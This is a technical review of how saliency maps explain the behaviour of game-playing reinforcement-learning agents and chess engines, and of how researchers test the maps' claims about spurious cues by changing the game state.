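Greydanus and colleagues also interpreted maps of agents that had no planted fault. Before they made maps of the Pong agent, they thought it was luring its opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming high. The maps highlighted the agent's own paddle, and they concluded that the agent had instead learned a precise series of moves and had overfit to one opponent. After the agent played its winning shot, the highlight moved to the ball.

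| Game | What the map highlighted | The researchers' reading | Did they alter the region? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three games with true hints | The hint pixels | The agent uses the hints | No, but control agents had random hints |
| Pong | The agent's own paddle, not the ball | It exploits a predictable opponent | No |
| Enduro | Distant mountains, not a nearby car | It uses them as a navigation anchor | No |
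| Ms. Pac-Man | Corridors, not the ghosts | It tracks changes in the corridors as a proxy for its own position | No |
| Frostbite | The goal at the top, not the next platform | The goal distracts it | No |

The Ms. Pac-Man reading led the researchers to check the game's rewards. They found that the agent received zero reward when a ghost caught it, which may explain why it hadn't learned to watch the ghosts. The Enduro reading has no comparable support. Greydanus and colleagues themselves found that maps of Breakout and Space Invaders agents were unfocused early in training, so the highlighted mountains could also be a sign that the Enduro agent hadn't learned much.

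### Why agents learn to use scenery

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a general account of how agents come to depend on irrelevant regions. They call it observational overfitting when an agent fits itself to features of the image that have no bearing on how the game works. They describe a frame from level θ as

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)),

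where s is the underlying situation, such as the positions of the objects. The function f produces what looks the same in every level, such as the character and the monsters. The function g_θ produces what varies from level to level, such as the background, and h combines the two into an image. Within one level, the background can reveal the situation as well as the objects do, so the agent can learn from either.

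A small example shows how training can lead an agent to use scenery. Suppose the correct action equals s, and the agent outputs a weighted sum of ten pixels, one showing a car and nine showing scenery. In the training level, all ten pixels equal s, so any weights that add up to 1 give perfect play. If the weights start at zero, gradient descent changes them all equally and stops when each is 0.1. Nine tenths of the output then comes from the scenery, and an accurate gradient map shows each scenery pixel as brightly as the car. In a new level where the scenery pixels stay at 0, the agent outputs only s/10.

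Song and colleagues derive a related result for a one-step linear control problem. Gradient descent can't remove the part of the policy that uses the background, so the agent necessarily does worse on new levels than on the training levels. In their experiments on a multi-step version of the problem, this gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of background dimensions.

They also found the effect in *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where a character runs through a scrolling landscape. The agent trained on 47 levels, with rewards for moving forward, and then played 11 new ones. Blur maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top left corner, along with clouds and textures. These all track progress through a level, since the timer advances and the background moves backwards as the character runs.

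Two further experiments support this interpretation of the scoreboard. When Song and colleagues showed an agent only the scoreboard, it still reached the training target of 5,000 points. This shows that the scoreboard contains enough information to do well on the training levels, but an agent that receives the whole screen might not use it. When the researchers instead covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average reward on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation between runs of 40. This is better evidence that the scoreboard had been hurting the agents' performance. Rewards on new levels remained far below 5,000, but the agents could still overfit to the clouds and textures, and they had not trained on those levels.

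How reliable a cue must be for an agent to learn it probably depends on the task. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a study of text-based agents, reports that agents learned superficial cues for choosing a tool, but that this largely disappeared when the cue matched the task less than about 80% of the time. The hint pixels matched the expert's choice in every frame.

### More varied levels

If agents use the background because it is reliable in training, more varied levels should make it less useful. Hilton and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Understanding RL Vision* using CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels in which a character jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They applied integrated gradients to a hidden layer of the network, grouped the results into features such as "coin" or "buzzsaw", and displayed how each feature raised or lowered the state value.

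When an agent trained on only 100 levels, its state value rose smoothly as it played. Hilton and colleagues took this as a sign that it had memorised how long each level lasted. The features behind the value focused on irrelevant background objects. They then trained two agents for each of seven numbers of levels, and two researchers judged what share of each agent's features they could interpret. The averages were:

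| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of its training levels, so training performance did not reveal the problem. Hilton and colleagues propose a "diversity hypothesis" that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training environment is varied enough, though they call it "highly unproven".

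The interpretability scores are rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could sometimes guess the number of training levels from the smoothness of the value graph, and they stopped rating when they thought the trend was clear. They also marked features down if the state value depended on background objects, so an agent that uses the background would score lower even if the attributions were accurate. The low scores at 100 levels may therefore reflect the agents more than the quality of the attributions.

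Hilton and colleagues tested some of their features by editing the network. When they removed the buzzsaw feature from the weights of an agent trained on freely generated levels, the share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its losses to other hazards barely changed. Making the buzzsaws invisible in the game raised the figure to 32.20%, so the network had other ways to detect buzzsaws that the researchers hadn't found. They don't report a similar edit for the background features of the agents trained on 100 levels.

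### Cues that nobody suspects

The hint pixels are easy to check on a map if you already know about them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for. They studied image classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds, and added a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

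To confirm that a classifier relied on the cue, the researchers added the cue to images from other classes. They called the classifier spurious if it then predicted the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and normal if it did so less than 10% of the time for every cue and class. They therefore knew which models had the fault without using saliency maps.

When the images contained the tag, gradient maps of the spurious hand X-ray model highlighted it. Their average similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag was 0.65, where 1 means identical. But maps of the normal model, which didn't rely on the tag, scored 0.56. Highlighting on the tag was therefore poor evidence that the model used it. The maps were also poor at revealing reliance on background blur, even when the researchers knew it was there.

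A user who doesn't know about the tag might only examine images without one, and a map can't highlight an object that is absent. On such images, gradient maps from the spurious and normal hand X-ray models had a similarity of 0.37. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the fault. That similarity is weak by their rule of thumb, so the maps differed, but a user with only one model has no second map to compare.

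Their study with 200 people is easier to interpret. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating of the spurious model was 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 without any explanation, whether or not participants had been told about possible cues. The only group that clearly rejected the model, with a median of 2, had been told about possible cues and used TCAV, a method that tests a model for concepts that the user names in advance.

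Researchers disagree somewhat about how general this failure is. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare explanation methods when the cue is unknown and argues that some of these methods may be effective.

With image-based agents, unlike these classifiers, the viewer doesn't have to choose the right images to see a cue such as a scoreboard, because it is present in nearly every frame. But a cue can also be an ordinary object that the agent uses in an unexpected way. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes an example in Pong. The agents' saliency maps looked sensible, highlighting the ball and both paddles, but the agents had learned to position themselves by the opponent's paddle. The game moves that paddle to follow the ball, and the vertical positions of the two have a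 correlation above 99%.

*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested that agents could use the opponent's paddle this way. Delfosse and colleagues discovered the shortcut through another type of agent, which uses a readable decision tree. The tree used the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, describe the shortcut in the ordinary network as undetectable, because the map leads people to think the agent understands the game. The highlight on the opponent's paddle is accurate, but the map doesn't show what the agent uses the paddle for.

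### Changing the region and measuring the score

The decisive test of whether an agent uses a region is to alter that region and measure how well the agent plays. Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent's paddle invisible while leaving it in play. The ball and the agent's own paddle stayed visible, so an agent that followed the ball should still have played well. Instead, scores fell to the level of random play. Tree-based agents that had learned without access to the opponent's position could play both versions, which shows that the altered game was still playable.

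The network might have failed because it had never seen a Pong screen without an opponent in training. A second version of the game tests this by keeping the opponent visible but stopping its movement after it returns the ball. Every object looks normal, and only the link between paddle and ball is broken. Performance dropped in this version too. These results support what Greydanus and colleagues suspected, that Pong agents overfit to the opponent. They don't confirm that the earlier agent ignored the ball, since it had a different design and a different saliency map.

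Recording more ordinary play wouldn't settle such questions, because the cue and the object would still move together. Dillies and colleagues had this problem with a program that infers a game's rules from recordings of the game's memory. The rule it produced was that the opponent's paddle copies the ball's speed, which fits almost all of the recorded play but is wrong. One remedy they propose is to change the ball's speed and see whether that directly changes the paddle's movement.

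*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extended the check to 17 Atari games and about 30 variations, most of which make the game easier or leave its difficulty roughly the same. In Freeway, for example, where a chicken has to cross a road, the variation stops all the cars. Every type of agent did significantly worse over the full set, although one, IMPALA, still averaged above human level. The researchers subtracted the scores of random play so that changes in the games' basic difficulty wouldn't distort the comparison. They also tested 128 people on 15 of the games, and the people adapted far better than the agents.

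A lower score shows that the agent depends on something that changed, but not necessarily on the region being studied. For example, stopping the cars in Freeway changes their positions over time as well as their speed. To support a claim about one region, researchers need to change only that region, and comparing the result with that of an equally large change elsewhere helps.

Recording what an agent does when it fails also helps show whether it relies on an irrelevant region. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes such a test for robot policies that follow spoken or written instructions. During training, task A always appears with an irrelevant visual cue A, and task B with cue B. The test swaps the cues, so the robot is told to do task A while seeing cue B. Among test episodes outside the training conditions, the "shortcut rate" is the percentage in which the robot attempts the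 task that matches the cue. A robot that freezes or drops the object has failed without taking the shortcut. The same swap would work for the hint pixels.

An unchanged score is harder to interpret, because the agent may have another cue to use in place of the one removed. For example, a Sonic agent that can't see the timer can still use the clouds. Researchers therefore have to remove such cues together as well as one at a time before they can conclude that the agent doesn't use them.

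## A chess move and the pieces that do not explain it

A region can also look irrelevant because the map is for a different output from the one the viewer has in mind, as with the value maps of Enduro. This is easier to see in chess than in Atari games, because a program can evaluate a chess position with one piece removed instead of blurring part of an image, and strong players can often say which pieces make a move work.

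*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) discusses a position in which the chess program Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to b6 (written Bb6). The bishop then attacks both the black rook on a5 and the black queen on c7. The move works only because a white knight on a4 would capture the queen if the queen took the bishop.

Stockfish 10, the version used in the study, scores positions with heuristic rules and searches through possible continuations. It is not an image-based agent, but it can supply a value for every legal move, which is all a perturbation map needs. A gradient map would be impossible because Stockfish isn't differentiable from input to output.

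### The white queen and the black pawn

The white queen on d1 plays no part in the attack on Black's rook and queen. Removing it still makes White's position much worse, which lowers the value of every move, including Bb6. Greydanus and colleagues square the change in the state value, and Iyer and colleagues measure the fall in the chosen move's Q-value, so both kinds of map highlight the white queen.

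Removing the black pawn on c6 barely affects the value of Bb6 but makes another bishop move, Bb4, more attractive. The policy map of Greydanus and colleagues adds up the changes in all the moves' scores, so it highlights the pawn as well.

Both highlights are calculated correctly, since White's prospects do depend on the queen and the value of Bb4 does depend on the pawn. Puri and colleagues object that neither piece explains why Stockfish played Bb6, and they designed a formula called SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to highlight neither.

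### Specificity and relevance

SARFA is meant to satisfy two conditions, specificity and relevance. Under specificity, a piece scores highly only if removing it lowers the value of the chosen move more than the values of the alternatives. The white queen doesn't meet this condition, because removing it lowers the value of every move about equally. Under relevance, a piece scores low if removing it mainly changes the values of other moves, as removing the pawn does.

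For specificity, SARFA converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function. If â is the chosen move in position s, its share is

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a),

where the sum covers all moves that are legal both before and after the removal. If s′ is the position without the piece, the drop in the share is

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â).

Adding the same amount to every Q-value doesn't change the shares, so a piece that helps all moves equally has a Δp of zero.

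For relevance, the formula leaves out the chosen move and computes shares among the remaining moves, written R(s, a). It then measures how far these shares shift, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

D = Σ R(s′, a) · ln[R(s′, a) / R(s, a)], summed over all moves except â.

D is zero if the other moves keep their relative standing, and grows as they change places. Puri and colleagues turn it into a similarity, K = 1/(1 + D), which falls from 1 towards 0 as D increases. The piece's final score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities:

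S = 2·K·Δp / (K + Δp).

A harmonic mean is low if either of its two values is low, so a piece should score high only if the chosen move's share drops a lot and the other moves are little disturbed.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has three moves with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, and chooses the first. Removing the queen lowers all three values by 1. Removing the knight lowers only the first value, from 2 to 0, and removing the pawn raises only the second, from 1 to 3. The agent always plays the best move, so the state value is that move's Q-value. The example also uses the Q-values as the raw action scores needed for the policy map.

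| | Queen removed | Knight removed | Pawn removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Q-values | 1, 0, −1 | 0, 1, 0 | 2, 3, 0 |
| State-value map | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Policy map | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Fall in the chosen move's Q-value | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| First move's share (0.67 before) | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Δp | 0 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| K | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |
| SARFA | 0 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The state-value map can't distinguish the three pieces. SARFA removes the queen from the map completely, which is an improvement on the other three maps. But it hardly lowers the pawn's score, which is 0.55 with the relevance penalty and would have been 0.58 without it (K = 1). The simple fall in Q, one of the formulas that SARFA was designed to replace, gives the pawn a score of zero, as Puri and colleagues want.

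A move's share can fall because that move gets worse or because another move gets better. *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)* (2020), the method's web page, calls the pawn irrelevant for the second reason. Δp doesn't distinguish the two cases, so only K can. But the second move was already the better of the two alternatives, so improving it doesn't change their relative standing much, and the pawn keeps its score. If removing the pawn raised the second move's value to 4 instead of 3, the pawn would score 0.65, more than the knight.

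An example with only three moves understates how much SARFA can lower an irrelevant piece's score. Real chess positions often have dozens of legal moves, and K can fall much further when one of many similar alternatives starts to stand out. If one of 30 equally good alternatives comes to dominate the rest, K approaches 0.23, and a piece with the pawn's Δp of 0.41 would score about 0.29. How well SARFA suppresses an irrelevant piece therefore depends on how many alternatives there are and how good they were to begin with.

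The SARFA score also depends on the units of the Q-values. Chess programs usually measure advantage in hundredths of a pawn, and the softmax gives different shares if the same advantage is written as 1 or as 100. Multiplying every Q-value in the example by 10 doesn't change the order of the moves, but it gives the knight and the pawn the same SARFA score, about 1.00. The published formula doesn't specify a scale, so anyone who uses it on a new agent has to choose one.

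SARFA's score also doesn't account for pieces that counted against the chosen move. Removing such a piece raises the move's share and makes Δp negative, but Puri and colleagues define the score as lying between 0 and 1. They acknowledge that removing pieces can't reveal the importance of an empty square, although an open line is often why a chess move works. They also acknowledge that scoring pieces one at a time can miss combinations, as with the two cars that are each enough to make an agent brake.

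### Forty players and fifteen puzzles

Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players to test whether the maps help people. The players' Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength, were between 1600 and 2000, and the puzzles had an average difficulty of 1800. Each puzzle appeared either without a map or with a map from one of three methods.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
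|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

Players did best with SARFA, and they did worse with either of the two older kinds of map than with no map. Puri and colleagues observed that the maps of Greydanus and colleagues often confused people by highlighting several pieces unrelated to the solution.

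However, their text contradicts the table. They call the maps of Iyer and colleagues "marginally better" than no map because they highlight few pieces. In the table, players with these maps solved less than half as many puzzles as players without a map, and took longer. Swapping the two rows wouldn't fix this, since the maps would then more than double the success rate, which isn't marginal either. They also claim in the introduction that SARFA improved accuracy by nearly 25% and cut the time by 31% compared with existing approaches, but neither figure matches a comparison in the table.

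The advantage of SARFA over no map is less affected by these problems. The table gives no margins of error, but if each player attempted every puzzle once and the conditions were equally common, there were about 150 attempts per condition. The difference of 16 percentage points would then be nearly three times its standard error, though this calculation treats attempts by the same player as independent, which they aren't.

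Even if the advantage is real, it is evidence that the maps were useful, not that they were faithful. Each puzzle has a single correct move, which a strong engine will usually find, so a map of the engine's move hints at the solution. A map that accurately showed how much Stockfish's evaluation depended on the white queen would distract players looking for the bishop move.

### Agreement with experts

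Puri and colleagues also compared the maps with human judgements. Three experts with ratings above 2200 marked the pieces important for the correct move in each of 100 puzzles, and a piece counted as important if at least two of them marked it. SARFA's scores matched these judgements better than the other two methods' scores did. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.92, which means roughly that a randomly chosen important piece scored higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one 92% of the time.

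On the same 100 puzzles, the harmonic mean of Δp and K did better than either alone, and better than their average, geometric mean or minimum. This supports using both conditions together. But Puri and colleagues don't report using separate puzzles to choose the combination and to compare SARFA with other methods, so some of SARFA's lead may come from choosing the version that suited these puzzles.

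The project's page, *Chess Saliency Dataset* (2020), describes a comparison with "what experts actually pay attention to". This is a test of plausibility under Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction. The experts didn't examine Stockfish's calculations, and a program could find the correct move for reasons that no expert would give.

Agreement with experts still carries more weight here than it would for a picture of scenery, because the rules of chess determine whether Bb6 works without the knight, and a strong engine has to get this right. SARFA's scores also come from changes in the engine's own output. The experts' marks mainly test whether the formula measures what a chess player would look for when explaining the move. For example, experts leave the white queen unmarked and SARFA leaves it dark, even though the engine's evaluation of the position depends heavily on it.

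Puri and colleagues also ran what they describe as a test of robustness. They removed a random piece that the experts had left unmarked, computed new maps, and again found an area of 0.92. They got the same figure after removing a piece that SARFA had scored as unimportant. The maps still agreed with the experts, but the test doesn't show whether Stockfish still chose the same move for the same reasons. A more direct test would remove pieces in the order of their scores and track how the engine's play changes. Pálsson (2024) describes two versions in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*. One finds the smallest set of pieces whose removal destroys an advantage, and the other finds the smallest set that is enough to keep it.

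Researchers can also use the rules of chess, instead of experts, to identify which pieces matter. In *Check Mate*, Mücke and Pfahler (2022) trained a network to decide whether a position is check (an attack on the king), checkmate (an attack that the king can't escape) or neither. The network was correct on about 99% of 10,000 new positions. For each checkmate, a program identified the essential pieces by removing pieces and testing whether the position was still checkmate. In one example, maps from four gradient-based methods highlighted the king and the attacking queen but gave little weight to two pawns that closed off the king's escape.

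Averaged over all the checkmates in the test set, maps made by removing pieces agreed almost perfectly with the list of essential pieces, with a correlation distance of about 0.05, where 0 is perfect agreement. The distance for plain gradient maps was 0.53. The network's output evidently depended on the essential pieces in most positions, and the gradient maps often failed to show it. This is evidence against the explanation that the network ignored the pawns and had merely learned that a queen near the king often means checkmate.

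The removal maps had an advantage, because the program that listed the essential pieces also worked by removal. Agreement was poor for positions without check, where the reference explanation consisted of all the squares the opponent controls. Mücke and Pfahler took the mismatch as a sign that the network uses other criteria. They may be right, but many of the controlled squares are empty, and a map made by removing pieces can't highlight an empty square. These maps would have disagreed with the reference even if the network had checked every controlled square as the rules prescribe.

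### Evaluating a position and explaining a move

A map that highlights the white queen would be appropriate if the question were how each piece affects White's chances of winning. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) makes such maps for a newer version of Stockfish. It converts the engine's evaluation into a probability that White will win and uses SHAP to divide that probability among the pieces. SHAP averages the effect of adding a piece over many combinations of the others. The paper contrasts this with SARFA, which is meant to explain why the engine chose a move.

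In one of Spinnato's examples, White has two rooks against a black queen, and the chances are equal. Each rook contributes +0.28 and the queen −0.56, so the contributions cancel and leave the starting value of 0.5. Removing a piece from the actual position has a different effect. Taking off one rook lowers White's probability by about 0.22, and taking off the queen raises it by about 0.50. Spinnato warns about this difference, which arises because SHAP also averages over boards with other pieces missing.

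The tutorial *Chess Value Saliency*, written for the tdhook library, computes four maps of one chess position, one for the best move and one each for the predicted probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Similarly, when Puri and colleagues applied SARFA to the three best moves in one position, the maps highlighted a pawn on g7 only for the queen move that protected it.

### "Why this move?" and "why this move rather than that one?"

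The black pawn on c6 is harder to dismiss than the white queen. In the worked example, the first move is still best if the queen is removed, but the second move becomes best if the pawn is removed. The pawn therefore helps explain why the agent played the first move rather than the second, though it is irrelevant to what makes the first move good.

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026; first published in late 2025) classifies saliency maps by the question each one answers. It distinguishes pointwise questions, such as "Why husky?", from contrastive questions, such as "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". It also classifies questions by granularity, which is whether they are about a single class, such as huskies, or a group, such as dogs. Fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu without helping to distinguish a dog from a cat, so a viewer who doesn't know which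 question a map answers can easily misread it.

To make a contrastive map, Elisha and colleagues apply an ordinary attribution method to the difference between two scores, f_A − f_B, in place of the score f_A alone. They tested their approach only on image classifiers, but the same subtraction works for an agent's Q-values. In the three-move example, the results are:

| Question | Quantity whose fall is measured | Queen | Knight | Pawn |
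|---|---|---|---|---|
| How good is the first move? | Q₁ | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Why the first move rather than the second? | Q₁ − Q₂ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Why the first move rather than the third? | Q₁ − Q₃ | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The knight matters in every row, the queen matters only to the value of the move, and the pawn matters only to the comparison with the second move. SARFA's scores of 0, 0.62 and 0.55 are closest to the second row. Its two terms partly conflict, because the specificity term poses a contrastive question by comparing the chosen move with all the others together, while the relevance term penalises pieces for affecting those other moves. The pawn's high score is a mistake only if the question was meant to be pointwise.

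People who publish a saliency map of an agent's decision should state which action it explains and which alternative they are comparing it with. In Enduro, maps for "why brake?" and "why brake rather than steer left?" could reasonably highlight different things. A car in the left lane might have no effect on the value of braking but still be the reason the agent didn't steer around the car ahead.

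Comparing an action's Q-value with those of a group of alternatives needs some care. For classifiers, Elisha and colleagues subtract the sum of the group's scores from the score of the chosen class. With the three moves, this gives 2 − (1 + 0) = 1 before the queen is removed and 1 − (0 − 1) = 2 afterwards. The queen reappears on the saliency map because removing it lowers every Q-value by 1, which lowers the sum of the two alternatives by 2. Subtracting their average instead gives 1.5 in both cases, so the queen's score returns to zero.

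## Breakout and Amidar, where claims drawn from maps were tested

People who look at a saliency map of an Atari agent usually have only the agent's play to compare it with, so they explain the bright regions by what they think the agent has learned. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected such explanations from published papers, then tested three of their own by changing the game itself.

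### Forty-six claims from eleven papers

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers that cited the original work on one of four kinds of saliency map. Eleven of them used maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, and together they made 46 claims.

| Kind of map | Claims | Claims that also explain the behaviour | Claims with a further experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
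| Object masking | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

In every claim, the researchers took the bright region to be what the agent was focusing on. In 40 of them, they also inferred what the agent had learned or why it acted as it did. Only three claims had further experimental support.

Two of those three claims come from Annasamy and Sycara. Their maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they put an extra pellet beside a path it had followed in training. The agent left the pellet and repeated its old moves. When they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down in Space Invaders, the agent kept trying to shoot from the left and failed to clear the ships. Rupprecht and colleagues made the other claim, that a Seaquest agent hadn't learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. They ran the agent several times and found that it mostly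 died of suffocation.

The survey's 46 claims come from a small group of researchers. Seventeen are from one paper by Yang and colleagues, and eight are from Greydanus and colleagues, though none of those eight is about their hint-pixel experiment.

Atrey and colleagues also complain that many claims are subjective or impossible to refute, citing a remark by Zahavy and colleagues that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy and shot at it. This criticism seems too strict, because a researcher could put a diver and an enemy in the same place in otherwise identical scenes. An agent that treats divers as enemies should shoot at both about equally often. Yang and colleagues' claim that an Enduro agent recognises dawn by the colours of the sky and mountains could also be tested by changing those colours. It is harder to think of any behaviour that would count against their claim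 that the agent "celebrates in advance" when the highlight moves from the cars to the mileage counter near the end of a race.

### Changing the pixels or changing the game

The main objection to the maps is about where in the system they intervene. An Atari game stores its state in memory, including the positions of objects and the score. A process F draws this state as pixels. The network turns the pixels into action scores, and the agent picks an action, which changes the state.

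A blur changes the pixels after F has drawn them, so the network receives a frame that no state of the game would produce. Atrey and colleagues warn that the network's function may not be well defined for such a frame. The network still produces an output, but it was trained only on frames that the game draws, so its response to a blurred paddle may tell us little about how it uses a paddle.

A researcher can instead change the state and let F draw the new frame. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change:

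- A distortion changes pixels but leaves the state alone. Most saliency methods do this.
- A semantics-preserving change alters the state but keeps the concept under study. Mirroring the Breakout wall, for example, moves a tunnel but leaves it a tunnel.
- A "fat-hand" change alters the state and the concept together, often by accident. Teleporting the player, for example, also changes the distance to every enemy.

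Masking an object does not necessarily distort the frame, because painting over an enemy may produce the same frame the game would draw with one fewer enemy.

Researchers can't change a game's state in the usual Atari emulator, which treats the game's program as a black box. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) therefore rewrote Atari games from scratch for *ToyBox*, which lets researchers pause a game, edit its state and resume play. Atrey and colleagues used *ToyBox* for all three of their tests.

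A properly drawn frame can still show a state the agent would never encounter. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) divides states into on-policy states, which the agent reaches in its normal play, off-policy states, which other play could reach, and unreachable states. If a game of Amidar starts with 3,000 points on the display, every digit looks normal, but the state is unreachable. Editing the state removes the smudges, but training may still not have prepared the network for the result.

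### A template for testable claims

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every claim in the same form:

{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}.

For Breakout, X is the bricks, R is the ability to recognise a partly finished tunnel, and B is moving the paddle to send the ball towards the tunnel. The template requires the researcher to name something to change (X) and something to measure (B), which a remark about celebrating doesn't.

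Their test of such a claim relies on the network's weights staying fixed after training. If the agent has a fixed representation of tunnels, they argue, the map should look much the same whenever a change to the game preserves the tunnel. If the pattern survives such changes, they count this as stronger evidence that the agent has learned the concept. They measure an object's brightness on the map as the average over a box centred on the object.

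All the maps come from feed-forward agents trained with A2C, an actor-critic method, for 40 million steps.

### The tunnel in Breakout

A Breakout player who clears a column of bricks can send the ball through the gap to bounce between the ceiling and the brick wall, which removes many bricks quickly. Greydanus and colleagues had reported that their agent entered a "tunneling mode" within a single frame, when the tunnel's location lit up on the saliency map and stayed bright until the agent finished the tunnel.

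Atrey and colleagues started from a frame whose map was bright over a tunnel. They mirrored the bricks from left to right, and then, in a separate test, the bricks, ball and paddle together. Both changes altered the pattern and strength of the highlight around the tunnel. When they slid the bricks sideways, the highlight dimmed if the tunnel moved left and brightened if it moved right, towards the paddle. Moving the ball and paddle to the far left as well didn't produce a matching pattern there. They concluded that the highlight depended heavily on location, and that it and the tunnel had merely appeared together.

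Sliding the bricks is weak evidence by itself, because it changes the distance between the tunnel and the ball, and a player who aims at tunnels might sensibly care less about one that is out of reach. Mirroring everything is a better test, since the ball bounces the same way on both sides. If the agent receives four stacked frames, the edit has to cover all four, or the ball will seem to jump across the screen. Atrey and colleagues present this test in pictures, without measurements, so readers have to judge by eye whether the patterns match, which is the practice they criticise in other people's work.

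Foley and colleagues had already tested tunnelling without any maps. They took each brick in turn, removed all the others in its column so that one hit would complete a tunnel, and timed how long an agent took to hit it. They repeated this 30 times per brick with each of two agents, both trained with a different algorithm, PPO. The median time ranged from 17 to 400 steps, depending on the brick. The agent trained for 10 million steps preferred to send the ball to the right, while the one trained for 50 million preferred the centre column. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) describe the same habit in *Toybox*, where agents hit the ball to predictable places however the bricks are arranged.

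This is better evidence against a general strategy of aiming at tunnels, because it measures the behaviour in question. The more experienced agent played very well, averaging 777 of a possible 864 points, but it was good at making only one tunnel. It might still aim at that tunnel. Atrey and colleagues allow for this when they write that the aiming hypothesis doesn't hold for all possible tunnels.

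An agent that has learned about tunnels may not treat them all alike. The network's convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere on the screen, but the fully connected layer after them has separate weights for each position. If tunnels nearly always open on the right during training, the network will probably learn little about tunnels on the left.

Suppose an agent's output includes the term 2r + 0l, where r is 1 if there is a tunnel on the right and l is 1 if there is one on the left. Filling in the right-hand tunnel changes the output by 2, and filling in the left-hand tunnel changes nothing, so an accurate map would be bright over a tunnel on the right and dark over its mirror image. The mirror test would then correctly refute the claim that the agent aims at tunnels, even though the map was accurate in both frames.

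Alternatively, the network may respond to that part of the screen whether or not it contains a tunnel. Researchers could tell the two cases apart by filling the original tunnel with bricks, leaving everything else in place, and checking whether the action probabilities change.

### The score in Amidar

In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the player has to travel along every passage while avoiding enemies. The saliency map was almost always bright over the player, as expected, but it was often just as bright over the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues proposed that the agent used the score to guide its movement around the board, which would let it follow similar paths in each game.

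They changed the displayed score in four ways and recorded the first 1,000 steps, averaging over 50 samples. The reward differed from that of normal play under all four changes, usually because the agent died early. But the brightness of the score followed nearly the same course as before. They then calculated how strongly the change in reward correlated with the change in brightness:

| Change to the displayed score | Object maps | Blur maps |
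|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 |
| Replaced by a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 |
| Fixed at one number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 |
| Started at 3,000 and lowered by 1 to 20 at every step | 0.119 | −0.09 |

These correlations are weak. With the largest, 0.274, one quantity accounts for about 7.5% of the variation in the other. Atrey and colleagues say that only one of the four results for object maps is statistically significant, but their table lists p-values below 0.001 for three of them. Neither count is very informative, because successive steps of a game aren't independent observations. The way the researchers handled deaths also affects the result. After an agent died, they carried its last reward forward and set the brightness to zero, so an early death changes both quantities regardless of what the map showed while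 the agent was alive.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that the maps leave the agent's behaviour underdetermined, meaning that the same brightness is compatible with different play. This is correct, but it doesn't make the maps inaccurate. A bright score on the map implies that the network's output depends on the score. The experiment supports this, because the agent played differently when the score changed. It played worse when the score was reset or replaced with random numbers, as one would expect if it used the score to keep its place in a memorised route.

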